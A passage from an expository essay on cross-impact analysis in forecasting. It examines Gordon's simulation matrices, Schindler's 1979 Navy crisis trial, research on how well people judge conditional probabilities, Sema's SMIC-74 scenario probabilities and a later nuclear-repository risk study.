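| If this event occurs | Its initial probability | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 4 becomes | 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Sixfold growth in the use of plastics | 0.15 | – | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
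| 2: More government intervention in innovation | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 3: Computers do much of chemical research | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4: The industry expands into textiles | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.15 |
| 5: Declining returns on conventional research | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | – |

Eight of the ten pairs in this matrix break the product rule. The two that satisfy it, plastics with computers and plastics with textiles, are the pairs in which neither event changes the probability of the other.

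Gordon then tests what would happen if computers took over much of chemical research (event 3) by setting that event's probability to 1 and running the matrix again. Event 5, declining returns on conventional research, has an initial probability of 0.20, which the expert said would drop to 0.05 if event 3 occurred. The simulation gives event 5 a probability of 0.13.

This result is strange. The expert estimated a probability of 0.05 on the assumption that event 3 occurs. Gordon has made event 3 certain, so that assumption holds, yet the program has replaced the expert's estimate with one more than twice as high.

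This happens because the program decides event 3 at a random point in each run, even though event 3 always occurs in this test. In about half the runs, event 5 is decided first, while its probability is still around 0.20. In the other half, event 3 is decided first and lowers event 5's probability to around 0.05. The average of the two is 0.125.

The order of events alone can reverse an outcome, even with the same random number. Suppose the number for event 5 is 0.11. If event 3 has already occurred, event 5 does not occur, because 0.11 is more than 0.05. If event 5 comes up first, it occurs, because 0.11 is less than 0.20.

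Gordon ran a second test in which government intervention was treated as certain. The two tests together give eight results that can be compared with the midpoint between the initial probability and the expert's answer. The midpoints are again new calculations.

| Event made certain | Event affected | Initial probability | Expert's answer | Midpoint | Gordon's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: Computers | 1: Plastics | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
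| 3: Computers | 2: Intervention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3: Computers | 4: Textiles | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| 3: Computers | 5: Declining returns | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| 2: Intervention | 1: Plastics | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| 2: Intervention | 3: Computers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2: Intervention | 4: Textiles | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0.09 |
| 2: Intervention | 5: Declining returns | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

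Every result is within 0.01 of the midpoint. The other events and sampling error can also shift the results slightly, but the simulation clearly reproduces only about half of each effect the expert described.

This would matter to anyone using the matrix to choose a policy. Gordon reads the second test as showing that government intervention would mainly raise the probability of declining returns, from 20 to 29 percent, but his imagined expert had said 40 percent. A company deciding whether to oppose the regulation would see less than half the increase in risk that its own expert expected.

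To study an event's effects, an analyst could have the program decide that event first. The result for declining returns would then start from 0.05 in the first test and 0.40 in the second, and any further change would come from indirect effects through the other events. Analysts run the simulation to find these indirect effects, since the expert has already given the direct ones.

### Jackson and Lawton's verdict in 1976

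Long before the manual, Jackson and Lawton examined the most common kind of cross-impact model, which combined initial probabilities with either conditional probabilities or estimated impacts. They concluded that it had too many probability problems to be used as a quantitative technique in its existing form. They still recommended it as a "vehicle for promoting discussion" and thought some of the results could serve as a rough guide.

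According to Schindler, they also observed that analysts could calculate half of the entries in a matrix from the other half. Once an expert has judged how event 2 affects event 1, the product rule determines how event 1 affects event 2. A matrix of ten events therefore needs 45 conditional judgments instead of 90. Asking for all 90 can be a useful check, but only if somebody compares the answers. Under Gordon's manual, the analyst asks for both and applies only the wider limits.

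They also offered bounds on the probability that several events would all occur or all fail to occur, as an alternative to the Monte Carlo runs. For example, the initial probabilities of events 1, 2 and 3 in the four-event matrix permit a joint probability from 0 to 0.25. That range may be too wide to help a planner, but it is all that the three numbers imply. A simulation would return a single figure within the range, and its precision would come partly from the program's assumptions about the order of events and how their influences combine.

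Their verdict is correct for a matrix of ordinary conditional probabilities. Whether it also applies to Gordon's depends on what his experts thought they were estimating.

### Impacts as causal claims

Gordon's standard question was "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" The word "new" suggests that event m happens first and the probability of event n then changes, which is also how the card game worked. On this reading, an impact is the effect that one event would have on the probability of another if it happened first.

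Such effects can differ by direction, as with the petrol ban and electric cars. Computers and declining returns in the chemical matrix are another example. If conventional research yields less and less, companies have a good reason to try computers, so the expert raises the probability of event 3 from 0.25 to 0.50. If computers take over much of the work first, the returns on research may not decline, so she lowers the probability of event 5 from 0.20 to 0.05.

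Both statements are sensible, and they could both be true. Treated as ordinary conditional probabilities, they imply joint probabilities of 0.10 and 0.0125, which differ by a factor of eight. An analyst who made the expert obey the product rule would force her to withdraw one of two sound observations about the industry because of a fault in the test.

There is some evidence that experts do answer this way. Mitchell and Tydeman reported early results from studies in which conditional questions often confused participants, who frequently took them to mean "If event A occurred (first), what is the probability of B occurring?" People who interpret the question this way give causal, time-ordered answers, whatever the analyst intended.

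Helmer openly adopted the causal interpretation. *Problems in futures research* (1977) presented a causal model that he said avoided the criticisms of "correlational" cross-impact analysis, which uses ordinary conditional probabilities. Because impacts in his model took effect after a delay, it had to keep track of which event came first.

Murray Turoff, an American specialist in computer-aided group communication, had proposed another version in 1972. He was interested in events that can happen only once, which usually have no record of how often they occur. A participant estimated the probability of each event, then revised her estimates as if she knew whether one of the events had happened. Turoff used these revisions to infer how she thought the events influenced one another.

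Turoff and Bañuls (2011) restate the reasoning in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*. They hold that probability estimates of causal relationships do not follow the probability calculus, and they draw an analogy with quantum mechanics, where an atom either is or is not in an excited state. The formula they borrow puts probabilities on a scale with no upper or lower limit, where 0.50 is at zero and influences add up. An event that adds 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, and a second event that adds another 1 raises it to 0.88.

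The scale is the logarithm of the odds, so adding influences is the same as multiplying odds, which is what Enzer did. This is a convenient way to combine influences, but the analogy with atoms is not evidence that experts' judgments about software or chemicals combine this way.

Turoff avoided random ordering. According to Gordon, Turoff formed a scenario by assuming that events with a probability of at least 0.50 occurred and that the rest did not. The same inputs therefore always give the same scenario, but an event with a probability of 0.51 is treated the same as one with a probability of 0.99.

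Turoff and Bañuls demonstrate a later version on software projects, using 18 events and Turoff's own estimates. In one run, they assume that an organisation is not in a technological business, prefers to buy its software ready-made, has managers who are not computer-literate and has no independent evaluation unit. The probability that development costs will greatly exceed the original estimate starts at 0.60, rises to 0.964 in the first step and ends at 1. They obtain the same scenario from a diagram of the strongest influences, and say that this seems to verify the approach. However, the diagram and the simulation come from the same matrix, so their agreement provides little evidence about real software projects.

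The causal reading is a good reason not to apply the product rule to the impacts, but the resulting probabilities, including those of finished scenarios, must still obey the ordinary rules. A manager who sees a probability of 0.964 will take it as the chance that the project goes over budget.

### What a causal simulation needs

If an impact applies only when B happens first, the simulation needs data on how often B happens first. Gordon's matrix doesn't contain this information, and random ordering in effect assumes that either event in a pair is equally likely to come first.

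The assumption can hide what the expert believes. In a run with only computers and declining returns, the joint probability is 0.0125 when the program decides computers first and 0.10 when it decides declining returns first, so the average is about 0.056. Two unrelated events with the same initial probabilities would have a joint probability of 0.05, so the output makes the events look almost independent even though the expert described two strong influences. The joint probability would be 0.03 if computers came first four times out of five, and about 0.08 if declining returns came first that often.

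Researchers had seen early on that the order of events mattered. The 1968 program included time lags and necessary predecessors, and Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future published a calculus for "sequence-dependent events" in *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (1972). The procedure in the 1994 manual is a step backwards in this respect, because it includes neither time lags nor predecessors.

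The manual also mixes the conditional and causal readings. Its limits on the experts' answers and its method for calculating the effect of an event not occurring both assume ordinary conditional probabilities, but the runs apply the impacts one after another, as if they were causal. An analyst who wants the causal reading has to drop the limits and ask the experts directly what happens when an event does not occur.

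Even this question needs a date. "Computers have not taken over by 1995" allows for a takeover in 1998, so it may affect declining returns differently from "computers will never take over". The same problem affects the initial probabilities. If they describe a world in which none of the other events has happened yet, then an event's absence changes nothing, as Gordon and Hayward assumed in 1968. Their assumption was crude, but it fits a causal model with isolated initial judgments better than the later correction does.

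A policy test also has to specify a date. Suppose that the 0.20 probability of declining returns is spread evenly over the forecast period, 0.10 in each half, and that computers cut the remaining probability to a quarter of its value. If computers take over at the start, the total drops to 0.05, the expert's own figure. If they take over at the end, it stays at 0.20. If they take over halfway through, it is 0.10 + 0.025, or 0.125.

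So Gordon's 0.13 could be about right for a change that arrives in the middle of the period. But his test doesn't specify that timing, and a planner considering a policy for next year needs the answer for an early change. Gordon and Helmer had already collected probabilities by time period, the kind of information the test lacked, in their 1964 survey.

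## A 1979 Navy trial and the difficulty of estimating conditional probabilities

A simulation that treats impacts as causes requires an estimate of which event is likely to come first. Mitchell and Tydeman included a question about this in the version of cross-impact analysis they published in 1978. In 1979 Schindler, a US Navy lieutenant, tried their method on ten people at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. He wanted to know whether it could help officials respond to an international crisis, when they have little time and can't trust much of what they hear.

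### Ten respondents and a war in Baluchistan

The respondents were nine naval officers and a civilian professor, all from a class on data analysis for naval intelligence. Schindler's crisis was fictional. Tribesmen in Baluchistan, a region that straddles Afghanistan, Iran and Pakistan, demand autonomy. Afghan troops with Soviet support drive them over the borders, Iran and Pakistan join the fighting, and the Soviet Union sends in forces of its own. (Soviet troops really did invade Afghanistan that December, though for other reasons.)

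The group brainstormed 29 events that might follow, including ten possible American responses. Some respondents said they knew too little about South Asia to take part. Others kept suggesting what might follow from the event just mentioned, which made Schindler doubt that people naturally think about events one at a time.

Each respondent then rated every event's probability and significance, and Schindler ranked the events by the sum of the two ratings. He thought six events were the most he could handle by hand. Since he wanted to compare American responses, he took the three highest-ranked American responses and the three highest-ranked other developments. That meant dropping civil war in Iran, which scored 1.22, and keeping an evacuation of American civilians, which scored 1.14.

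| Event | Average initial probability |
|---|---|
| Soviet and Afghan forces gain control of Baluchistan | 0.60 |
| The Soviet Union builds up its Indian Ocean squadron | 0.80 |
| The Soviet Union airlifts supplies to Afghanistan | 0.72 |
| The United States sends a carrier task force to the Indian Ocean | 0.76 |
| The United States evacuates its civilians | 0.84 |
| The United States offers to negotiate a ceasefire | 0.64 |

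### Five questions for each pair

Six events make 15 pairs, and Mitchell and Tydeman's method asks five questions about each, so every respondent faced 75 questions. These are the questions for the Soviet airlift and the American carriers, with the group's average answers:

- How probable is the airlift if the carriers go first? (0.75)
- How probable are the carriers if the airlift comes first? (0.81)
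- How probable is the airlift if the carriers have already failed to go? (0.73)
- How probable are the carriers if the airlift has already failed to happen? (0.75)
- If both happen, how probable is it that the airlift comes first? (0.56)

The respondents chose from fixed options instead of writing down these numbers. For the first four questions, they said whether the probability would rise, fall or stay the same, and picked the size of the change from a list that ran from "only slight" to enough to make the event certain or impossible. For the last question, they used a seven-step scale.

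The five answers and the two initial probabilities determine the probabilities of eight outcomes, which differ in which events occur and which event is settled first. Adding the probabilities of the two outcomes in which both events occur gives the joint probability, and dividing that by one event's initial probability gives the ordinary conditional probability of the other. An expert can therefore describe a strong influence in one direction and a weak one in the other without breaking the product rule. Gordon's 1994 manual does not include a comparable procedure.

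### An error in the calculation

Schindler worked out the eight values for every pair and found that all 15 pairs were inconsistent. The middle column below gives his figures for the airlift and the carriers. The last column gives a new solution of the same equations, using the same averages.

| Outcome | Schindler's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Airlift, then carriers | 1.4 | 0.311 |
| Airlift, then no carriers | 0.32 | 0.073 |
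| No airlift, then carriers | −1.4 | 0.123 |
| No airlift, then no carriers | −0.47 | 0.041 |
| Carriers, then airlift | 1.1 | 0.244 |
| Carriers, then no airlift | 0.37 | 0.081 |
| No carriers, then airlift | −1.5 | 0.092 |
| No carriers, then no airlift | −0.55 | 0.034 |
| Total | −0.73 | 1.00 |

His figures can't be probabilities, and the fault lies in the calculation, not in the respondents' answers. One of Mitchell and Tydeman's equations requires the eight values to add up to 1. Contradictory answers would make some of the values negative, but the total would still be 1. His total is −0.73. His figures reproduce the five average answers but not the two initial probabilities.

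The recalculated values are all positive and fit the initial probabilities and all five answers. The joint probability is 0.555, the probability of the carriers given the airlift is 0.77, and the probability of the airlift given the carriers is 0.73. For each of the 14 pairs recalculated, out of 15, all eight values are positive. The mistake may lie in the published formula, Schindler's copy of it or his use of it. He chose this method partly because the calculations looked simple enough to do without a computer.

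So his main finding is wrong, at least for those 14 pairs. But the corrected result is only weak evidence that the respondents estimated well. Every average answer in the 14 pairs is within 0.11 of the initial probability, and answers that differ so little from it are easy to reconcile. Averaging also lets one person's increase cancel another's decrease, so ten people could each contradict themselves and still produce a coherent average. Mitchell and Tydeman used averages partly because this reduced the number of inconsistent pairs.

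### What Schindler did next

Mitchell and Tydeman's procedure repaired inconsistent answers by looking for the closest set of estimates that obeyed the rules. Schindler rejected it because fifteen repairs would have taken too long by hand, and he expected them to turn too many of his figures into zeros. He also thought Enzer's limits would destroy at least half of the information. He left the figures uncorrected, so he could not generate scenarios or compare the American responses.

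Instead he looked for signs of logic in the order of the figures. He ranked the eight outcomes for each pair of events and matched those that differed only in whether the first event happened, such as "airlift, then carriers" and "no airlift, then carriers". For seven of the 15 pairs of events, the highest-ranked outcome was matched with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. He calculated that a random ranking would produce this pattern about 1 percent of the time, and concluded that the respondents had reasoned consistently but perhaps not in probabilities.

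This was a weak test even on his own figures. He chose the pattern after seeing the rankings, and four of the seven pairs qualified only because he settled ties or near-ties in its favour. The pattern appears in none of the 14 recalculated pairs.

Schindler concluded that cross-impact analysis would remain a "developmental methodology" until researchers understood how people interpret the questions, though he still thought it useful for making experts spell out their view of a problem. His conclusion relied heavily on the faulty calculation, but the respondents' complaints did not depend on it. They understandably found the questions monotonous and the wording tortuous, since the forms referred to events by number and asked about the "prior non-occurrence" of one of them. Respondents had two days for each of two batches, so in a real crisis officials would have spent up to four days on six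 events, when the questions looked only 14 days ahead.

### The count of judgments and the shortcuts it encouraged

An ordinary matrix requires n(n − 1) conditional judgments for n events. With Mitchell and Tydeman's five questions per pair, the number is two and a half times as large.

| Events | Ordinary matrix | Mitchell and Tydeman's method |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 75 |
| 10 | 90 | 225 |
| 29 | 812 | 2,030 |
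| 40 | 1,560 | 3,900 |

If Schindler had kept all 29 candidate events, each respondent would have faced 2,030 questions. Analysts have found many ways to ask fewer or easier questions, but each method leaves something out.

| Shortcut | Example | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the list of events | 29 events reduced to six in the Navy trial | Any influence of the events dropped |
| Asking for an impact on a scale | "A fair bit" or "a lot" in the Navy trial | The conditional probability the expert had in mind |
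| Analysts filling in the cells | Gordon and Hayward's estimates in 1968 | What outside experts know, and how far they disagree |
| Asking about one direction only | Jackson and Lawton's half-matrix | A check on whether the two answers agree |
| Asking only about pairs | Gordon's manual | The combined effect of two events on a third |
| Ignoring non-occurrence | The 1968 program | An event's probability if another fails to happen |

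The scale in the Navy trial made the question easier to answer but the answers much less precise. Its five sizes of change stood for 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of the total possible change. An event with a probability of 0.60 could therefore rise only to 0.62, 0.64, 0.70, 0.80 or 1.00, so a respondent who believed it should be 0.90 could not give that estimate.

Mitchell and Tydeman also suggested that if people found the questions about non-occurrence too hard, the analyst could approximate the joint probability from the other answers. Schindler reports that the error in this approximation is small for independent events but reaches 10 to 20 percent for highly correlated ones, which are the pairs a cross-impact study is meant to find.

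Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) made a more ambitious case for asking only about pairs. In *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, they argued that analysts need only the initial probabilities and the conditional probabilities for pairs, because these leave little room for higher-order conditional probabilities to vary. That may be true of some sets of events, but not of the two coins in the first section, where the same answers about pairs fitted two different joint probabilities.

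### How well people estimate conditional probabilities

Gordon acknowledged that cross-impact analysis assumes conditional estimates are, in some applications, more accurate than direct estimates of an event's probability, and wrote that "this is unproved".

Moskowitz and Sarin found in several controlled settings that people's conditional probability estimates often violated the conditions for coherence. How often this happened depended on whether people were reasoning from cause to effect or from effect to cause, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely. Violations fell significantly when people had a joint probability table to work with, like the four-cell table for the petrol ban. This makes sense, since both conditional probabilities in such a table come from the same joint probability.

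Asking for joint probabilities instead does not avoid the problem. Moskowitz and Wallenius (1984), in *Conditional Versus Joint Probability Assessments*, found frequent violations in both kinds of estimate, and the table helped with both. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability of the least likely event, and as a group they greatly overestimated the combined probability. An analyst who needs a joint probability therefore has good reason to ask for the component probabilities and multiply them.

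The case is weaker for conditional probabilities. Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, tested people's estimates against a population whose answers were known. They asked 107 engineering undergraduates 24 yes/no questions about themselves, grouped into 12 pairs of a supposed cause and its effect. One pair was having a mother with blue eyes and having blue eyes oneself. Another was running regularly in high school and running regularly now. They then asked 58 graduate students to estimate the proportions and paid them according to their accuracy.

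For half the pairs, a graduate student reasoned from cause to effect, estimating how many undergraduates had blue-eyed mothers, what share of those had blue eyes themselves, and what share of the rest did. For the other half the student started from the effect. Either set of three answers determines the other set, so Burns and Pearl could compare each direct estimate with one they calculated from the opposite set. For the share of blue-eyed students with blue-eyed mothers, for example, the calculation is

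P(mother|student) = P(student|mother)P(mother) / P(student)

The researchers made 48 such comparisons and found a statistically significant difference in only nine. The calculated estimate was better in five of the nine and the direct one in four. Reasoning from cause to effect did better six times and worse three times, which surprised the researchers, who had expected a clearer advantage. They warned that breaking an estimate into parts does not always improve it.

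The graduate students took 20 to 30 minutes to make their 36 estimates. At that pace, a matrix of ten events would take about an hour, and a matrix of 40 events would take between 14 and 22 hours.

Burns and Pearl also describe two earlier studies. In 1975, Armstrong and colleagues asked people to estimate quantities such as the pounds of tobacco processed in the United States in 1972. Breaking the question into smaller ones helped, especially when people knew almost nothing about the answer. In 1973, Gettys and colleagues found that direct judgments about students' heights, scores and subjects were almost as accurate as calculated ones. Calculation was clearly more accurate only in their second experiment, a version of the textbook problem about drawing from urns. Experts on the chemical industry may be more like the people judging students than those judging urns, since they know their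 subject and have no formula for it.

The best evidence for conditional questions is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), which reports two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. The students estimated some probabilities directly. For the others, they considered a related event and gave conditional probabilities, which the researchers combined. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when the students retook the questionnaire.

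The proposed explanation is that combining the answers reduces random errors and moderates extreme judgments, because the law of total probability makes P(A) a weighted average of P(A|B) and P(A|not B). If B has a probability of 0.50 and each conditional estimate is typically off by 0.10, independently of the other, their average is typically off by about 0.07.

A cross-impact study gets this benefit only if its participants estimate P(A|not B) directly. Gordon's procedure calculates P(A|not B) from the initial P(A), so recombining the two conditional probabilities returns the initial P(A), with whatever error it had. Multiplying conditional probabilities to get a joint probability doesn't average out their errors either.

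### Coherent answers and accurate answers

An expert's answers can be coherent and still be wrong. A forecaster who gives a treaty a 0.10 chance of success and a 0.90 chance of failure is coherent, but badly wrong if the treaty succeeds. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) treat coherence and accuracy as separate standards of good judgment.

There is still a mathematical reason to expect some benefit from repairing incoherent answers. Suppose another forecaster gives the treaty a 0.70 chance of success and a 0.50 chance of failure. The closest pair of numbers that adds up to 1 is 0.60 and 0.40. This repair slightly lowers the total squared error whether the treaty succeeds (from 0.34 to 0.32) or fails (from 0.74 to 0.72). Such an improvement is guaranteed for rules that only add probabilities. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the product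 rule, which multiplies them, so repairing a cross-impact matrix could make some answers worse.

Researchers have found larger gains in experiments that combine the repair with other steps. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites work in which accuracy improved when researchers made each person's probabilities coherent and gave more weight to people whose original probabilities were more coherent. Incoherence can be a sign that someone is guessing or not paying attention, and researchers can detect it before anyone knows the outcome.

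Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested this on intelligence analysts, who are much closer to Schindler's respondents than students are. Analysts trained in a standard technique for weighing evidence against competing hypotheses were no more accurate than analysts who used no set method. But when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1 and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent. Part of that gain came from the averaging, which helps even when everyone's answers are already coherent.

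## SMIC-74 and the probabilities of whole scenarios

Jean-Claude Duperrin and Michel Godet developed SMIC-74, a French version of cross-impact analysis, at the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), France's atomic energy agency, and published it in 1974. The method already included, as a central step, adjusting an expert's answers until they were coherent. While Gordon's program produced revised probabilities for single events, SMIC-74 produces a probability for every scenario, so that a company can rank the possible futures and plan for the most likely one.

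*Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000* (Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux, 1975) describes an early trial of SMIC-74. A group from the CEA and EDF, the state electricity company, met throughout 1974 to work out which events might change the course of nuclear power by 2000. Godet then moved to Sema, a French consulting firm whose clients for futures studies included the Paris airport authority, the Bank of France and Algeria's industry ministry. Godet's later handbook, *La caja de herramientas de la prospectiva estratégica*, still includes the method, under the name Smic-Prob-Expert.

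### Six events in the future of offshore oil

Sema's *Prospective et aide à la décision*, a brochure from about 1979, explains the method through a study of offshore oil. Several companies paid for the study to find out how many ships, platforms and pipes the industry would need by 1990.

Sema's analysts first listed about a hundred variables and recorded in a table which ones directly affected which. They then multiplied the table by itself several times to count the longer chains of influence, which could change the variables' ranking a good deal. In a 1972 study of nuclear power, the difficulty of finding reactor sites rose from 32nd to 10th place out of 51.

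For the offshore study, the analysts settled on six events, which can combine in 64 ways. The table shows the situation in 1975 and the three scenarios for 1990 that Sema chose to develop.

| Event | 1975 | Reference scenario | American scenario | Southern scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps its world leadership | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The OPEC countries stay united | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
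| The major oil companies keep their power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reserves outside OPEC's control grow greatly by 1980 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A minimum oil price protects energy investments | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offshore activity grows strongly | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Sema sent a questionnaire to several dozen experts in governments, banks, oil companies, international organisations and universities. SMIC-74 uses an initial probability for each event, and its probability when each other event, taken one at a time, does or does not occur. Six events therefore require 6 + 30 + 30 = 66 answers.

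The reference scenario, in which all six events occur, had the highest average probability across the experts. The brochure gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether this one was 10 percent or 40. Sema's analysts then described how the world might get from 1975 to each of the three outcomes, and forecast the demand for drilling equipment in each.

### Fitting scenario probabilities to an expert's answers

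Sema expected the experts' answers to be partly incoherent. It assumed that each expert had an overall picture of the future in mind, which the separate answers described imperfectly. The computer therefore calculates a set of scenario probabilities that comes as close as possible to the answers, with each probability at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

For every ordered pair of events, the SMIC-74 program calculates P(A|B)P(B) and P(A|not B)P(not B) from the expert's answers. The first product should equal the total probability of the scenarios in which both events occur, and the second should equal the total probability of the scenarios in which A occurs without B. The program finds the scenario probabilities that minimize the sum of the squared differences between these products and totals.

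In the earlier example of the petrol ban and electric cars, the expert gives the ban an initial probability of 0.50 and electric cars taking the lead 0.60. She gives the ban a probability of 0.75 if electric cars take the lead and 0.125 if they don't. She gives electric cars 0.70 with a ban and 0.30 without one. As in the first section, the 0.70 makes her answers inconsistent, because they give two different probabilities for both events happening, 0.45 (0.60 × 0.75) and 0.35 (0.50 × 0.70). The best fit to her answers is a probability of 0.40 for both events, 0.05 for the ban alone, 0.15 for electric cars alone and 0.40 for neither.

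The correction lowers the initial probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, and raises the probability of electric cars given a ban from 0.70 to 0.89. This is sensible, since 0.90 would have agreed with the expert's other five answers. But nobody asks her whether 0.70 was a mistake. If she meant it as a causal claim, as Gordon's experts may have meant theirs, it did not need correcting.

### Three events and one missing number

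The fit produces a single set of scenario probabilities when there are two events, but with three or more, many sets can fit the same answers equally well.

Suppose a shipyard will make money on a new drilling platform only if the oil price stays high, the government opens a new area to drilling, and a rival yard closes. An expert gives each event a probability of 0.50 and each pair a joint probability of 0.25. Every conditional probability is then also 0.50, so the three events seem unrelated.

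Call the probability that all three occur t. The probabilities of the other seven scenarios follow from it by subtraction.

| Scenario | Probability | Lowest t | Independent events | Highest t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | t | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| High price and new area only | 0.25 − t | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| High price and closure only | 0.25 − t | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| New area and closure only | 0.25 − t | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
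| High price only | t | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| New area only | t | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Closure only | t | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.25 − t | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

No probability can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The last three columns all agree exactly with what the expert said, but in one the platform is certain to lose money, and in another it has a one in four chance of success. The two extremes of t correspond to the coin example from the first section, with the third event occurring when the coins differ in one case and when they match in the other.

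The same subtraction gives limits for any three events. The joint probability can't be higher than that of any pair, or than the value at which the probability of "none" reaches 0. Nor can it be lower than 0 or than

P(A and B) + P(A and C) − P(A)

or the two similar expressions that start from B and C.

How much the range matters depends on the events. If each event has a probability of 0.50 and each pair 0.45, the probability that all three occur is between 0.40 and 0.45. Pairwise answers are nearly enough in that case, and Moskowitz and Sarin argued that they generally are. They are less adequate for rare events. If three safety systems each have a 0.10 probability of failing and each pair has a 0.01 probability of failing together, the probability that all three fail could be as high as 0.01, ten times what an analyst would get by assuming independence.

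The gap widens quickly with the number of events.

| Events | Scenarios | Free probabilities | Fixed by initial and pairwise judgments | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 63 | 21 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 55 | 968 |

Six events make 64 scenarios, and because the scenarios' probabilities must sum to 1, 63 numbers are enough to determine them all. Coherent answers fix 21 of these numbers, namely the six initial probabilities and the 15 joint probabilities of pairs. The 42 missing numbers are the joint probabilities of the 20 groups of three events, 15 groups of four, six groups of five and the single group of six.

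Sema's 66 questions do not determine the 63 unknowns, because if the expert is coherent, 45 of her answers follow from the other 21. Those 45 help to catch mistakes but give no information about how three events combine.

### The rule that picked one answer

Sema acknowledged that many sets of scenario probabilities could fit equally well. It chose the set that gave the most probable scenario the highest possible probability. It reasoned that most experts answer the questionnaire with one outcome in mind that they think is clearly more probable than the rest.

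Some experts probably do, but an analyst who believes this could ask the expert which outcome she has in mind instead of using the rule to infer it. In the shipyard example, the rule doesn't even identify a single outcome. The most probable scenario has a probability of 0.25 at both extremes and less anywhere in between, so the rule allows either extreme. The program might report that the platform can't succeed or that it has a 25 percent chance, depending on something as arbitrary as the order in which it checks the scenarios. The ranking would also flip, because the four scenarios that share first place at one extreme are impossible at the other.

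Even without a tie, the rule overstates the case for the leading scenario. The probability it reports is an upper limit, the highest that the fitted judgments allow for any scenario, but a manager would naturally read it as a best estimate.

The rule also gives many scenarios a probability of zero. Sema noted that only about 15 of the 64 offshore scenarios had a probability above zero for any one expert. Much of this is a result of the arithmetic, not a finding about the oil industry. Sema applied its rule with the simplex algorithm, which looks for solutions at the corners of the range of possible answers. With 21 numbers and the total fixed, a corner can have at most 22 probabilities above zero. At least 42 of the 64 scenarios would therefore get a probability of zero even if the expert thought they could all happen. The shipyard table shows the same effect on a small scale, with four zeros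 at each extreme and none in the middle.

Sema averaged the results across experts, and a scenario with zero probability in one expert's results might be the most probable in another's. It also shortlisted about ten scenarios, leaving out only those with little probability for any expert. Leaving out improbable scenarios may do little harm to a company that wants three contrasting stories to plan around, but it is a bad way to estimate the risk of an accident, because the improbable scenarios may be the dangerous ones.

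### Ranges of risk

In *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) designed a version of the method for estimating the overall probability of an accident. They multiply each scenario's probability by the probability of an accident in that scenario, and add up the results. Leaving out a dangerous scenario makes the total too low, unless the analyst compensates elsewhere.

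They define a cross-impact as the ratio P(A|B)/P(A), which Roponen and Salo later adopted, so each judgment has an exact meaning in probability theory. The expert may give a range instead of a single number. In their main example, a major earthquake makes the rapid decay of a concrete barrier between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. Each statement limits the scenario probabilities, and the computer keeps every set of probabilities that satisfies all the limits.

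It also checks coherence during the questioning. Before each new question, it calculates the lowest and highest answers consistent with the expert's earlier ones. Suppose the shipyard's expert gives each event a probability of 0.50, and says that a high oil price would raise the probabilities of a new drilling area and of the rival's closure to 0.90 each. Then the probability of a new area, given the closure, must be at least 0.80. An answer of 0.60 would pass Enzer's limits, which consider only two events at a time, but here the expert would see before answering that it conflicts with her earlier answers.

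At the end, the computer finds the lowest and highest overall risk consistent with the judgments. The analyst can call the system safe if the highest risk is below the tolerable level, or unsafe if the lowest is above it. Otherwise, the analyst has to gather more information.

Salo and colleagues tried this on a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. They considered nine factors, such as earthquakes, water flow and cracks in the concrete, which combine into 1,152 scenarios. They defined risk as the probability that people would receive a radiation dose above a safety threshold.

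| Information used | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| Ranges for the probabilities of single factors | 0.576 |
| The same, plus the links between factors known to be related | 0.571 |
| The same, plus a statement that six of the nine factors are almost unrelated to one another in pairs | 0.427 |

The figures are only illustrative. Salo and colleagues took the inputs from an earlier model of the site and warned that the results do not show how safe it actually is. The links that a cross-impact study usually focuses on hardly lowered the limit, while the statement about unrelated factors lowered it by a quarter. An analyst who records nothing about the pairs that seem unrelated would lose most of the reduction.

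Factors can be unrelated in pairs without being fully independent. Salo and colleagues equate full independence with having every ratio equal to 1, but the shipyard's three events all have ratios of 1 and may never all occur together. The limit of 0.427 therefore has to allow for some combined effects among the six factors that the earlier model ruled out, which errs on the side of caution, as a safety study should.

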